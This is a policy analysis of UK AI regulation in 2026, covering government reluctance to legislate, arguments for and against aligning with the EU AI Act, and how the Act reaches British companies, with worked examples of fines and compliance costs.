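After ten evidence sessions, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but none coordinates the overall response, so some people can't get redress. The committee heard of AI systems flagging workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and of prisoner profiling that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people.

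It also objected that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. A small employer using the ranking software, for example, could lose a discrimination case because of a flaw in the model that only the seller could have found. Whether the employer could recover the money from the seller would depend on their contract, which the seller probably wrote.

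The committee wants an AI bill and a new regulator. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026), the committee's 20 recommendations would require developers as well as users to carry out due diligence, and would ban systems that infer emotions. Much of this resembles the EU AI Act, and some of it could go further. The committee proposes prior approval for high-risk activities, whereas the EU will let sellers of hiring software assess their own compliance.

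But the committee did not present the EU's law as the answer. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026) that no country had an approach to AI "that is fit for purpose". Someone can therefore think British law is inadequate and still oppose alignment.

The government replied on 20 November, six days after the two-month deadline. It emphasised the continuing role of specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter. A reasonable argument for this approach is that a single AI regulator would need to understand hospitals, banks and hiring, and would overlap with bodies that already do. Governments have also argued since 2023 that lighter rules leave more room for innovation.

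This reply is much stronger for banking than for recruitment, because expertise doesn't help if no regulator has the relevant power. The government could fill many of the gaps without a new regulator, but it would still need legislation. For instance, it could require sellers of hiring software to test it for bias and let the equality commission inspect the results.

### The AI law that Labour promised

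The law Labour originally promised would not have filled these gaps. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, Keir Starmer's new government said it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful AI models. This would have applied to companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not to most companies that sell hiring software. The speech did not announce a specific bill.

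In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate in 2025 to make AI companies' voluntary safety commitments binding. By June 2025 ministers were instead planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright and have to wait for a later session of Parliament. That October a witness told Parliament's human rights committee of rumours that the consultation on the bill had slipped into the new year. The government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected it to do little about existing systems such as ChatGPT.

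Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave AI more prominence by promoting Kanishka Narayan, already the minister responsible for AI, who now attends Cabinet. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) argued in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that Burnham had inherited strengths, above all the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. No draft law was ready for Parliament when he took office.

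Pressure for a bill grew in September. The human rights committee published its report on the 14th, and by then even OpenAI supported binding British rules for the few companies that develop the most capable models. That week, a government spokesperson said the existing framework may not "always be sufficient". The spokesperson added that any new measures would be based on evidence and aimed at identified risks, Business Quarter reported, but did not announce a bill. A week later, Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

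Narayan sounded less open to legislation at Labour's autumn conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He also argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, because the country lacked the necessary energy and data centres and its copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there.

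This is a weak argument against an AI law. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said Narayan was overstating the legal position. Developers may train models in Britain on material they own or license, and those that use other material without permission mainly risk a lawsuit from the copyright owners. Copyright law also does nothing about a dangerous model that a company trains in California and sells in Britain.

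On 12 October the government announced several measures that did not need an AI bill. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and was considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the government soon proposed adding powers over AI companies to that bill. These steps concern security, and none would change the position of someone rejected by hiring software.

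In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, more than two years after the King's Speech.

### International agreement first

The government's plan to seek agreement through the G20 before legislating dates from Burnham's speech at the United Nations in September. Koopman (2026) reports in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that Burnham compared the plan to the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common principles through the G20 and then put them into their own laws.

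He gave more detail in his evidence to senior MPs on 30 November. Britain wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published a transcript of the exchange, in which Burnham sets out four principles:

- Humans can tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
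- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, perhaps while working inside the companies.
- Developers direct AI towards beneficial uses and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham accepted that technology might move so fast that governments would need safeguards before the summit, but the government has set no timetable for a bill. In Collins and Elmore's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written exchange in Parliament, the Foreign Office said it would give full details of its G20 priorities only after the Miami summit, where Britain takes over the presidency.

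The main argument for this order is that most leading AI developers are based in the United States or China. A British law could regulate what they sell in Britain, but it would have less influence over how they train and test models at home. Common principles would also spare companies from following different rules in every country. Britain could then write its law once, instead of passing one now and changing it after the summit.

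The comparison with 2008 is less encouraging on timing. Bank regulators agreed on the Basel III capital rules in 2010 and revised them in 2017, and Britain scheduled the last major part for January 2027. Their committee in Basel had been writing common standards since the 1970s, and AI has no international body with that kind of record. G20 agreements aren't legally binding, so Britain would have to pass a law to make the compact's principles enforceable. If ministers wait for the summit, they will have at most 21 months to pass it before the next general election.

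Reaching an agreement will be hard too. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles. On the day of Burnham's UN speech, Donald Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. By late November Burnham was describing his principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" and crediting Trump with the word "guardrails". That may help diplomatically, but it doesn't show that the United States would accept independent checks on its companies.

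Even a successful compact would leave much of British AI law unchanged, because its four principles are mainly about the risk that people lose control of very advanced systems. The G20 could adopt all four, and Britain could make them law, without requiring sellers of ranking software to check whether the software treats men and women equally.

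## Why does the government refuse, and how strong are its reasons?

Ministers, officials and their supporters give four main reasons for keeping British AI law separate. They argue that lighter rules attract investment, that alignment would damage relations with the United States, that Britain would have to follow rules it has no vote on, and that the EU is still rewriting the Act. The argument about votes is the strongest, but it applies only to dynamic alignment. The argument about investment is the most common, but the evidence for it is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

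### The dispute of April 2026

A dispute inside Keir Starmer's government made several of these arguments public. In March 2026 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said Britain wanted to align more closely with the EU on business regulation to help the economy grow (Reuters, *Reeves says Britain to align more with EU rules*, 2026). In the same speech she promised more money for AI and quantum computing.

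In April someone leaked a plan for a law that would let the government adopt EU rules without full parliamentary approval. The aim was something close to a single market between Britain and the EU. Ministers at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI, told the Financial Times they feared that the EU's AI rules would be among those Britain adopted.

City AM's *Starmer’s Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation* quotes one person who knew about the discussions as saying AI regulation was "the biggest concern by far". A source said that Britain's "more laissez-faire approach" was "seen to have attracted investment", which is a weaker claim than saying it did. TechRepublic reported that the same source wanted opt-outs from EU rules but thought they would be hard to negotiate. An official worried about losing the "freedom to flex"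 between Brussels and Washington.

The critics also feared that Britain would have to copy the EU's "Made in Europe" purchasing rules. They were thinking of countries such as France, which had recently stopped its public sector from using Microsoft and Zoom software. But the AI Act contains no such rule, so Britain could adopt all of it and still buy from Microsoft.

These were anonymous remarks by people trying to win an argument inside the government. On the record, ministers praised the British approach without ruling out alignment. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, called the approach "pragmatic, not dogmatic" and said it gave Britain "a real edge". Peter Mandelson, then ambassador in Washington, had gone further in July 2025 while promoting a technology partnership with the United States. He said Britain was "benefiting from not being bound by European Union regulation", according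 to Bloomberg Government's *UK-US Tech Union Benefits From Brexit, British Ambassador Says* (2025).

On 20 May 2026 the Conservative MP Charlie Dewhirst asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, to rule out tying British technology companies to a legal framework that could hold back growth. Narayan did not rule this out, according to *EU Regulatory Alignment* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. He said that Britain's share of European venture capital was at its highest for 16 years, and that the government would repair the "botched Brexit deal" while maintaining "British sovereign strength" in AI.

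Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June, when several deals with the EU were almost ready. He had planned to complete them in July at a summit with the EU, according to Euronews' *Will Prime Minister Andy Burnham move the UK closer to Europe* (2026), but the two sides postponed the summit. *Not even a new 'reset'* (2026), on the Open University blog The European Union and the UK, argued that Burnham's EU policy then looked much like Starmer's. On AI, however, the government took a more definite position in November, when it publicly rejected the alignment that technology ministers had opposed in private that spring.

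### Do lighter rules attract investment?

Britain does attract a lot of money for AI. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, British AI companies raised $13.8 billion in 2025 from venture capital, which is investment in young private companies in exchange for shares. AI companies in all 27 EU countries together raised $15.8 billion. That is about $200 per person in Britain and $35 in the EU.

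Britain did even better in the first half of 2026. British AI companies raised $9.6 billion, up from $2.1 billion a year earlier, according to figures from the data company Tracxn reported in Crowdfund Insider's *UK Artificial Intelligence Funding Rockets Higher* (2026). Tracxn's figure for Europe was $13.6 billion, which almost certainly includes Britain, because the regional figures would otherwise add up to more than the world total of about $331 billion. If so, the rest of Europe raised only about $4 billion.

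Another data company, Dealroom, put the British total for the same six months at $12.6 billion, according to UKTN's *Record AI investment drives strongest UK startup funding since 2022* (2026). Munchau bases his argument on that figure, which he gives in euros. He calls AI one of the rare success stories of Brexit and credits Britain's choice of different rules.

But a few companies account for most of the money. Five of them raised more than $7 billion of Tracxn's $9.6 billion, and the AI Act would put few duties on most of what they do:

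| Company | Raised, January–June 2026 | What the AI Act would mean for it |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs (drug discovery) | $2.1 billion | Little. The Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research. |
| Nscale (data centres) | $2 billion | Little. The Act regulates AI systems and models, not the renting out of computing power. |
| Wayve (self-driving technology) | $1.2 billion | Little directly. The EU regulates AI in cars mainly through vehicle law. |
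| Ineffable (AI research) | $1.1 billion | Possibly the duties for general-purpose models, depending on what it builds. |
| FluidStack (computing for AI) | $843 million | Little, for the same reason as Nscale. |

Investors in four of these five companies seem to have had little reason to worry about the Act. All the other British AI companies together raised less than $2.5 billion. The number of funding rounds fell from 74 in the first half of 2025 to 69 a year later, according to UKTN's *UK AI funding skyrocketed in first half of the year* (2026). If light rules were making it much easier to build an AI company in Britain, we would expect more rounds.

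Something similar happened in the EU. Investors based there put $6.8 billion into local AI companies in 2025, 83.3% more than in 2024, while the number of deals fell from 438 to 392, according to S&P Global (2026). The AI Act was in force by then. Investors in the UK and the EU were making fewer but larger deals under different rules, so the trend probably has more to do with the world market than with either set of rules.

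Three deals worth $6.7 billion made up about half of the funding Britain raised in 2025. Without them, Britain still raised about three times as much per person as the EU did with its own large deals included. Factors other than regulation could plausibly explain this lead.

**Capital.** A start-up that wants to raise $1 billion needs investors with very large funds. *GDPR and Home Bias* counts 137 American venture funds of more than $1 billion since 2013, and only 11 in the EU. The OECD found that British investors put $20.7 billion into AI companies worldwide in 2025, more than the $14.5 billion from investors in the whole EU. London was a leading financial centre long before anyone proposed an AI law.

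**Talent.** Google DeepMind began as a London start-up in 2010, when Britain was an EU member. Isomorphic Labs grew out of it, and a former DeepMind researcher founded Ineffable. Business Chief's *UK Companies Lead the Way in AI Leadership* reports that 27% of the skilled technology workers who joined Britain's technology sector in 2025 came from AI and machine learning, up from 16% in 2021. Investment presumably attracted some of these workers, so it may explain part of the increase.

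Warren Stephens, the American ambassador in London, told a business conference that Britain's energy costs were deterring both British and American companies from investing, according to City AM's *US ambassador*. For a company choosing where to build a data centre, the price of electricity probably matters far more than the AI Act's rules on software used in hiring.

Early research on the Act has produced mixed results. No study appears to have compared AI investment in Britain and the EU while separating the effect of regulation from the effects of capital, talent and energy costs. The closest rigorous evidence concerns an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018.

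*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* used data on funding rounds from 2014 to 2019 to compare industries that rely heavily on data with industries that don't, in Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR. This comparison removes changes that affected all European industries and changes that affected data-heavy industries in both places. It found a relative decline of 19.2% in one type of funding round in Europe's data-heavy industries, those with American investors but no EU investors.

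The study gives the government's argument some support, because it suggests that EU rules can put off American investors. But it measures only one type of investment round, not total investment. Britain also kept the GDPR after Brexit, so its AI boom happened under nearly the same data protection law as the EU's.

The AI Act has had little time to drive investors away, since its high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027. Investors could have reacted to those duties in advance, but the rules for general-purpose models already apply and have not cut off funding for the companies they cover. Munchau reports that France's Mistral, which develops such models, raised about $3 billion in September 2026. That is more than any British AI company raised in the first half of the year.

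Light rules may still help somewhat, especially small companies that sell only in Britain, since companies that also sell in the EU have to follow the Act there anyway. Britain is good at attracting AI investment, but the investment figures would look much the same if the main causes were London's investors and DeepMind's former staff.

### The risk to relations with Washington

In late March 2026 Stephens warned that closer ties with the EU could harm Britain's relations with the United States. He was responding to a plan to put 76 European rules, in areas such as agriculture and food standards, back into British law. He said the rules would be "a problem" to the extent that they affected American trade. Stephens did not single out AI, and he acknowledged that Britain had to do what was best for itself.

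Copying the AI Act could still cause trouble with the United States, because many of the companies that build the most capable models are American. If Britain adopted the chapter on general-purpose models, a British regulator might be able to fine OpenAI or Google, as the Commission already can. In February 2025 Donald Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose taxes or regulations discriminated against American companies (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). OpenAI and Google already follow the rules in the EU, so the extra work would be modest, but Trump might still object to the fines.

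Britain's main agreement with the United States in this area is the Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025. It covers joint research, cooperation on AI policy and standards, and the promotion of exports of AI models and data centres. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it, mostly in AI infrastructure. A British minister could reasonably worry about putting that money at risk.

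However, the deal ran into trouble within three months even though Britain had no AI law. The two governments disagreed about British rules on American farm products, online safety and digital taxes. Talks had restarted by February 2026 but had not settled the disputes over online safety and tax by late October. Companies also abandoned some of the investments, and OpenAI withdrew from one in April.

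The tax at issue is Britain's digital services tax, which takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to groups with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and more than £25 million from British users. It raised £944 million in the 2025–26 tax year, 17% more than the year before, according to TechRepublic. Trump says it is unfair to American companies, and his administration has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

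In April 2026 technology ministers worried that aligning with the AI Act would prevent Britain from making exceptions to the tax for American companies. The Act contains no rules on tax, so alignment would not affect Britain's freedom to cut it. In August Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss the tax, although it reportedly wanted to keep it until countries agreed on a global replacement.

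Staying outside the Act therefore hasn't protected Britain from American pressure. Alignment could still add another dispute to the three existing ones, but the government has accepted a similar risk before. The food agreement it is negotiating with the EU would tie Britain to the EU's food standards, even though the United States wants Britain to let in more American farm products. The government is pursuing the agreement anyway because it expects large benefits for trade.

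Some critics say Britain is replacing dependence on Brussels with dependence on Washington. Kirkwood asks whether Britain will give up its powers to regulate technology companies in return for closer ties with the United States. Before he became prime minister, Burnham suggested he would enforce the rules on technology companies more firmly. Days before he took office, British diplomats assured Trump's officials he would not target American companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

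Britain also depends on American AI. Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that the Trump administration's 2026 decision to cut off access to Fable, a model made by the American company Anthropic, caused "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States. In December, EconoTimes reported, Jonathan Reynolds argued that Britain's reliance on American systems was a reason to avoid rules that could make them harder to get.

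If Britain depended on the EU, a treaty would list the rules it had to follow and set out how to resolve disputes. Britain would know what it had agreed to, but it could not refuse an individual rule without breaking the treaty. Britain has no such treaty with the United States on AI, so it can legally refuse any American request, but it can't predict the next one or the consequences of refusing. The "freedom to flex" that the official wanted to protect is worth much less if Britain can only use it to refuse the EU.

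Britain might try to avoid choosing between the EU and the United States. In *To converge or not to converge that is the question*, the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk asks whether Britain could follow the EU on goods and the United States on services, and whether the EU would accept that. AI would be hard to divide this way, because the same company might sell a medical scanner with AI inside, which is a good, and online software that helps doctors read the scans, which is a service. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommended that Britain develop national strengths and alliances that would give it more influence. An alliance with the EU could do that without Britain promising to copy EU laws. According to Shepherd's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (2026), technology companies welcomed proposals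 in November 2026 for a UK-EU digital partnership that would include AI.

### Rules without a vote

The British government has made this argument most clearly about finance, where the industry association UK Finance also opposes dynamic alignment, according to NEWSru.co.il. Britain has similar grounds for wanting control over AI rules, because its AI industry is large by European standards. On the OECD's figures, British companies received 47% of the AI venture capital invested in Britain and the EU in 2025. Under dynamic alignment, the EU would write the rules for both, and Britain would have no vote on them.

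AI rules also change quickly, and the Commission can change some of the most important ones itself. Suppose it lowered the 10^25 threshold and a small British developer's model fell into the systemic-risk tier. British ministers might be able to object while the Commission was consulting. But once the decision was final, Parliament could not keep the old threshold without breaking the agreement with the EU.

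Even some people who see a case for alignment have wanted Britain to set its own threshold for which AI models to regulate. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank that generally favours closer ties with the EU, argued in July 2024 that following EU rules on the most powerful models would do little harm. But it criticised the Commission's broad discretion over which models to regulate, and recommended that Britain set higher and clearer thresholds so that only a handful would be covered. Britain could do that in its own law, but not if it had promised to follow the EU's.

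Parliament could also lose influence. Under the plan leaked in April, ministers could have adopted EU rules without full parliamentary approval, leaving MPs with little control over rules that Britain had no vote on in Brussels. A different law could give Parliament a proper vote on each change, but rejecting one would still break Britain's promise to the EU.

But the government has accepted this arrangement for food and is negotiating it for carbon markets and electricity, so it evidently does not think that following rules without a vote is always wrong. The case for doing so depends on what Britain gets in return, and the EU has made no public offer that would help British AI companies as much as fewer border checks would help food exporters. If the EU made such an offer, for instance by treating British approvals of AI medical devices as equal to its own, the government would have to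 weigh it against the loss of control.

Another reply is that Britain already has to live with EU decisions it can't vote on. The City AM commentary *Data mining exposes the tension between EU alignment and AI ambition* argues that regulatory freedom has "too often meant friction", because industries that trade with the EU cannot ignore its rules. According to Сизов, Burnham told Labour members in September that Brexit had not let Britain "take back control" of its rules as the Leave campaign had promised. In the dispute over cloud contracts, for example, Britain has had to lobby from outside the EU against a law that could shut out its companies.

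This reply is right about exporters, but under dynamic alignment Britain would also give up control over its domestic market. The Act now binds British companies only in connection with the EU. Dynamic alignment would extend it to a hospital in Leeds that uses software from a company in Manchester, even if neither does business in the EU.

British experts still have some influence on the technical details. The British Standards Institution remains a member of the European bodies writing the standards for the Act. It can help draft them, but under EU law only members from the EU and its closest partners, such as Norway, can vote on standards that the Commission has requested. This role is useful for British companies, but it doesn't give the UK a vote on the law itself.

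### The EU's own doubts about the Act

Critics of the Act can point out that the EU itself has changed its mind about parts of it. According to Travers Smith's *AI, tech and IP* (2026), the Commission designed its 2025 package of amendments to simplify and soften digital rules that were widely thought to hold back innovation and competitiveness. Before the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus amendments to the Act, Richard Windsor, who runs the research firm Radio Free Mobile, called the EU's approach a "disaster" and said it needed softening immediately.

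Britain has a good case for waiting before copying the high-risk rules. Companies still need technical standards, and the Commission has yet to decide which duties to relax. If Britain legislated now, it would copy rules that no company has yet had to follow. By 2028 it could see how much the rules cost, whether they catch biased hiring software, and how often companies avoid them by leaving old products unchanged. Waiting would leave British job applicants without those protections for longer, but applicants in the EU don't have them yet either.

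The same amendments also make alignment less burdensome. Smaller companies have less paperwork and face lower maximum fines, and British companies would have at least a year to prepare for the high-risk duties. A minister who opposed the Act in 2024 because it was too strict should therefore oppose it less now. If the EU keeps softening its rules, any advantage Britain gets from lighter ones will shrink.

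Which argument is stronger depends on the kind of alignment. Waiting makes most sense if Britain plans to copy the rules once, because a copy made today could soon be out of date. Under dynamic alignment, Britain would also adopt the EU's amendments, so its rules would stay current. But British companies would face the same uncertainty that companies in the EU have just faced. The delay to the high-risk duties became law only days before the original deadline. Had Britain been aligned in this way, its companies would have had to prepare for that deadline without knowing for certain that it would move, and the British government could not have promised them a delay.

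The case for waiting covers only part of the Act. Most of the bans and the chapter on general-purpose models already apply, and the Omnibus hardly changed that chapter. Britain may have other reasons not to copy these parts, but it can't reasonably say that it is waiting for the EU to settle them.

### Which reasons count against limited alignment?

| Reason | Copying part of the Act into British law | Following the whole Act as it changes |
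|---|---|---|
| Investment | Depends on what the part would cost companies | Some force, but the evidence is thin |
| Relations with Washington | Matters mainly if the part affects American companies | Matters more, since it covers American model developers and any future rules |
| No vote on the rules | Does not apply, because Parliament could change its copy | Strong, unless the EU offered valuable access in return |
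| The EU is still amending the Act | Good reason to wait for the high-risk rules, but not for the bans or the chapter on models | Weak, because Britain would get the amendments too |

Only the arguments about investment and Washington could count against every form of alignment, and the strength of both depends heavily on which rules Britain adopts. In November the government refused to accept the Act as a condition for closer relations. The argument about votes is a good reason for that refusal, because the EU would probably want Britain to adopt later changes to the Act as well.

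That does not justify rejecting every rule in the Act. Parliament could, for example, copy the EU's wording to ban software that reads employees' emotions. Britain would still control the rule, and such software is not the main business of any of the five companies that raised most of the AI investment in early 2026.

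## Which British companies must follow the EU AI Act anyway?

A British company has to follow the EU AI Act if it sells AI systems or models in the EU, and sometimes if a customer uses the AI's results there. The UK's refusal to align doesn't change this, because the Act's reach depends on where the AI is sold or used as well as where a company is based. Northern Ireland is a special case because some EU rules on AI apply there or soon will.

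### How the Act reaches companies outside the EU

Three of the categories in the EU AI Act's *Article 2* matter most to British companies:

- Providers that put an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based.
- Deployers located in the EU, such as the Paris office of a British bank.
- Providers and deployers outside the EU, if someone uses the output of their AI system in the EU.

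The third category closes a loophole described in *Recital 22* of the Act. Without this rule, an EU company could avoid the Act by sending its data to a contractor abroad, which would run a high-risk system there and return only the results. For example, a German employer could pay a firm in London to rank its job applicants.

The wording leaves some doubt about how far the rule goes. Article 2 applies if the output "is used" in the EU, while the recital refers to output "intended to be used" there. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) calls this a material difference. Under Article 2's wording, a British company could come under the Act because a customer used the results in France without telling the company. Courts use recitals to interpret a law but can't use them to override its articles, so a company that relies on the recital's wording is taking a risk.

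The Act exempts some work wherever it happens, including AI solely for military purposes or scientific research. A British company can also develop a system in the UK without following the Act, even if it plans to sell the system in the EU later.

### One company and three customers

Suppose a company in Bristol makes the software for ranking job applicants. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines confirm that such tools are high-risk, including when a business uses them to choose freelancers. From 2 December 2027, the duties would fall as follows:

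| Customer | Duties of the Bristol company | Duties of the employer |
|---|---|---|
| British employer hiring in Britain | None under the Act | None under the Act |
| German employer | All the provider's duties, plus a representative in the EU | The deployer's duties |
| British employer using the results to hire in France | Probably the provider's duties, but probably no representative | The deployer's duties |

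Only British law applies when a British employer hires in Britain, with a possible exception for candidates who live in the EU. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* warns that a British company may come under the Act if it uses a recruitment tool to assess them. But if someone in Lyon applies for a job in London, the employer would have a good argument that the Act doesn't apply, because Article 2 depends on where someone uses the tool's output, and the recruiter is using it in London to fill a job there.

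A Bristol company that sells hiring software to a manufacturer in Stuttgart puts that software on the EU market. It then has all the duties of a provider, from checking for bias to attaching the CE mark. The manufacturer has to supervise the software and tell applicants it is being used.

The Bristol company must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it sells there. Under Article 22 of the Act, the representative checks that the company has completed its paperwork and its conformity assessment, keeps copies for ten years, and answers the authorities' questions. If the representative has reason to believe the company is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the authorities why.

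Representatives can be fined too, as Friedl (2025) points out, so a careful one will want to see many internal documents and will charge for the risk. If a German reseller imports the software under the Bristol company's name, the reseller must check that the company has a representative. A competitor in Munich doesn't need a representative. The Bristol company would need one even if Britain copied the Act word for word, unless the EU agreed to drop the requirement.

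Suppose a clothing chain in Manchester uses AI software to rank applicants for a shop in Lille, then sends the shortlist to the shop's manager. The chain is using the output in France, so it has to follow the Act as a deployer. A rejected applicant in Lille could ask the chain to explain how the software affected the decision.

The Bristol company probably has to follow the Act as well, even if it has never sold anything abroad. On a strict reading it isn't a provider, because the definition that Osborne Clarke reproduces covers companies that place a system on the market or put it into service, and the Act defines both terms by reference to the EU. But a court would probably reject that reading, because it would leave Article 2's rule on the output of foreign providers with very little to cover.

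The duty to appoint a representative applies only to companies that make a high-risk system available on the EU market. The Bristol company has supplied its software only in Britain, so this duty does not apply to it.

The Bristol company could ask its customers where they recruit and forbid them by contract from using the results in the EU. That would help if courts follow the recital's wording, but it might not if they follow the article's. A French authority could also find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the EU. It would be easier to collect one from the clothing chain, which has a shop in Lille.

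British developers that release a new general-purpose model in the EU already have duties there and need a representative. Friedl notes that free and open-source models are exempt from the representative requirement unless they pose systemic risk.

### The maximum fine for a small and a large company

For a breach of the high-risk duties, the two limits in the EU AI Act's *Chapter XII*, €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, lead to very different maximum fines for small and large companies:

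| Company | 3% of turnover | Fixed limit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with a turnover of €8 million | €240,000 | €15 million | €240,000 (the lower) |
| Large, with a turnover of €2 billion | €60 million | €15 million | €60 million (the higher) |

Without the rule for smaller firms, the small company's maximum fine would be almost twice its annual turnover. A start-up that belongs to a large group usually can't benefit from the rule, because the EU considers who owns a company when defining whether it is small.

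Worldwide turnover includes sales unrelated to the EU or to AI. If the large company earns only €20 million a year in Germany, its maximum fine is three times its German sales. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, published by the American think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Nagrath (2026) objects that fines can far exceed the revenue from the AI product involved.

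This is a fair concern for a company with few European customers, which might decide that selling there isn't worth the risk. But a maximum fine based only on AI sales in the EU could be too small to deter a very large company. The authorities must also consider how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate or negligent, and how far the company cooperated, so most fines should be well below the maximum.

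### What compliance might cost

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the final text. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs come to about 5% to 9% of the system's value. The figures are based on the estimated time for each task, multiplied by typical labour costs.

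These figures leave out the largest expense for many young companies, a quality management system. The same research estimated that a new one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain. The Centre for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with Nagrath's think tank, argued in 2021 that a high-risk AI system could cost a smaller business up to €400,000. That is roughly the top set-up cost plus one year of maintenance, so the figure applies only to a company without a quality management system. Medical device makers normally have one already, but software start-ups often don't.

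The Bristol company would incur most of this cost with its first sale in the EU. If its only German customer paid €50,000 a year, the income wouldn't even cover the maintenance. Ten such customers would bring in ten times as much, while the cost would rise by much less. The Act is therefore more likely to deter a small company considering its first EU customer than one that already has many.

All these figures are rough at best. When the EU revised the Act, the European Commission acknowledged that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected", partly because national authorities and assessment systems were late. The revision has since reduced the paperwork for smaller firms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Government Explanatory Memorandum* (2024) accepts that exporters of high-risk AI might face new administrative and financial burdens, but doesn't say how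 large.

### Why British test certificates don't count

A product such as a medical scanner needs approval from a notified body, an outside organisation that the EU recognises for that kind of testing. British laboratories lost this status after Brexit. A scanner maker in Cambridge therefore has to use a notified body abroad, for example in the Netherlands, even if a nearby laboratory could run the same tests.

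With mutual recognition of conformity assessments, the scanner maker would have more assessors to choose from and might get an appointment sooner.

Britain already accepts the EU's CE mark for many products, so the scanner maker can often use one approval in both markets. This saves it from paying for two sets of tests, but gives companies that export to the EU a reason to avoid British laboratories altogether.

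The EU makes agreements with countries outside the single market to recognise each other's tests. Reland (2026), in *UK-EU Regulatory Divergence Tracker*, reports that the EU was preparing to negotiate one with South Korea, although it had rejected British proposals for one.

### How far the Act applies in Northern Ireland

Most of the Act does not apply in Northern Ireland. The Windsor Framework, part of the Brexit withdrawal agreement, lists the EU laws still in force there. The AI Act amends some of those laws, and the amendments apply automatically. The rest of the Act is new law, which would apply there only if the UK agreed.

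| Rules | Position in Northern Ireland |
|---|---|
| Articles 103–107 and 109 of the Act | Apply already |
| AI requirements for machinery | Due to apply from 2 August 2028 |
| The rest of the Act | Doesn't apply unless the UK agrees |

The articles that already apply have little effect. They require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain later rules for vehicles, ships' equipment and railways. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* records that the Assembly's scrutiny committee decided in July 2024 not to hold an inquiry into these articles.

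The machinery rules matter more. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) explains that the Act would originally have regulated AI in machinery directly, so those duties would not have applied in Northern Ireland. The Digital Omnibus simplified the Act by moving them into the EU's Machinery Regulation, which is on the Framework's list. The EU therefore extended some of the Act's requirements to Northern Ireland without needing British agreement.

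The new requirements will cover AI in types of machinery that the EU lists for outside testing, if the AI keeps people safe or could endanger them if it failed. After meetings with industry, including two in Belfast, the government thinks few machines currently qualify.

Members of the Assembly can try to block an updated EU law through a procedure called the Stormont Brake. At least 30 members from two or more parties must ask the UK government to use it. The law must also differ significantly from the old one and have a significant, lasting effect on everyday life in Northern Ireland. The Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee's *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) concluded that the machinery change met neither of the last two conditions. The committee's online survey received no responses.

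#### How the rest of the Act could apply

Hersey reported the British refusal in May 2025. In August 2026, however, the business department wrote that the EU still wanted the Act to apply in Northern Ireland and that the UK "has not yet taken a decision".

The EU's formal proposal is also narrower than the "full effect" that Hersey described. The Council of the European Union's *Annex to the proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) would add the Act only so far as it concerns selling products, or putting them into service where that affects their free movement. This would clearly cover an AI system that controls lift doors. It is less clear whether it would cover the Bristol company's software if an employer in Belfast used it over the internet.

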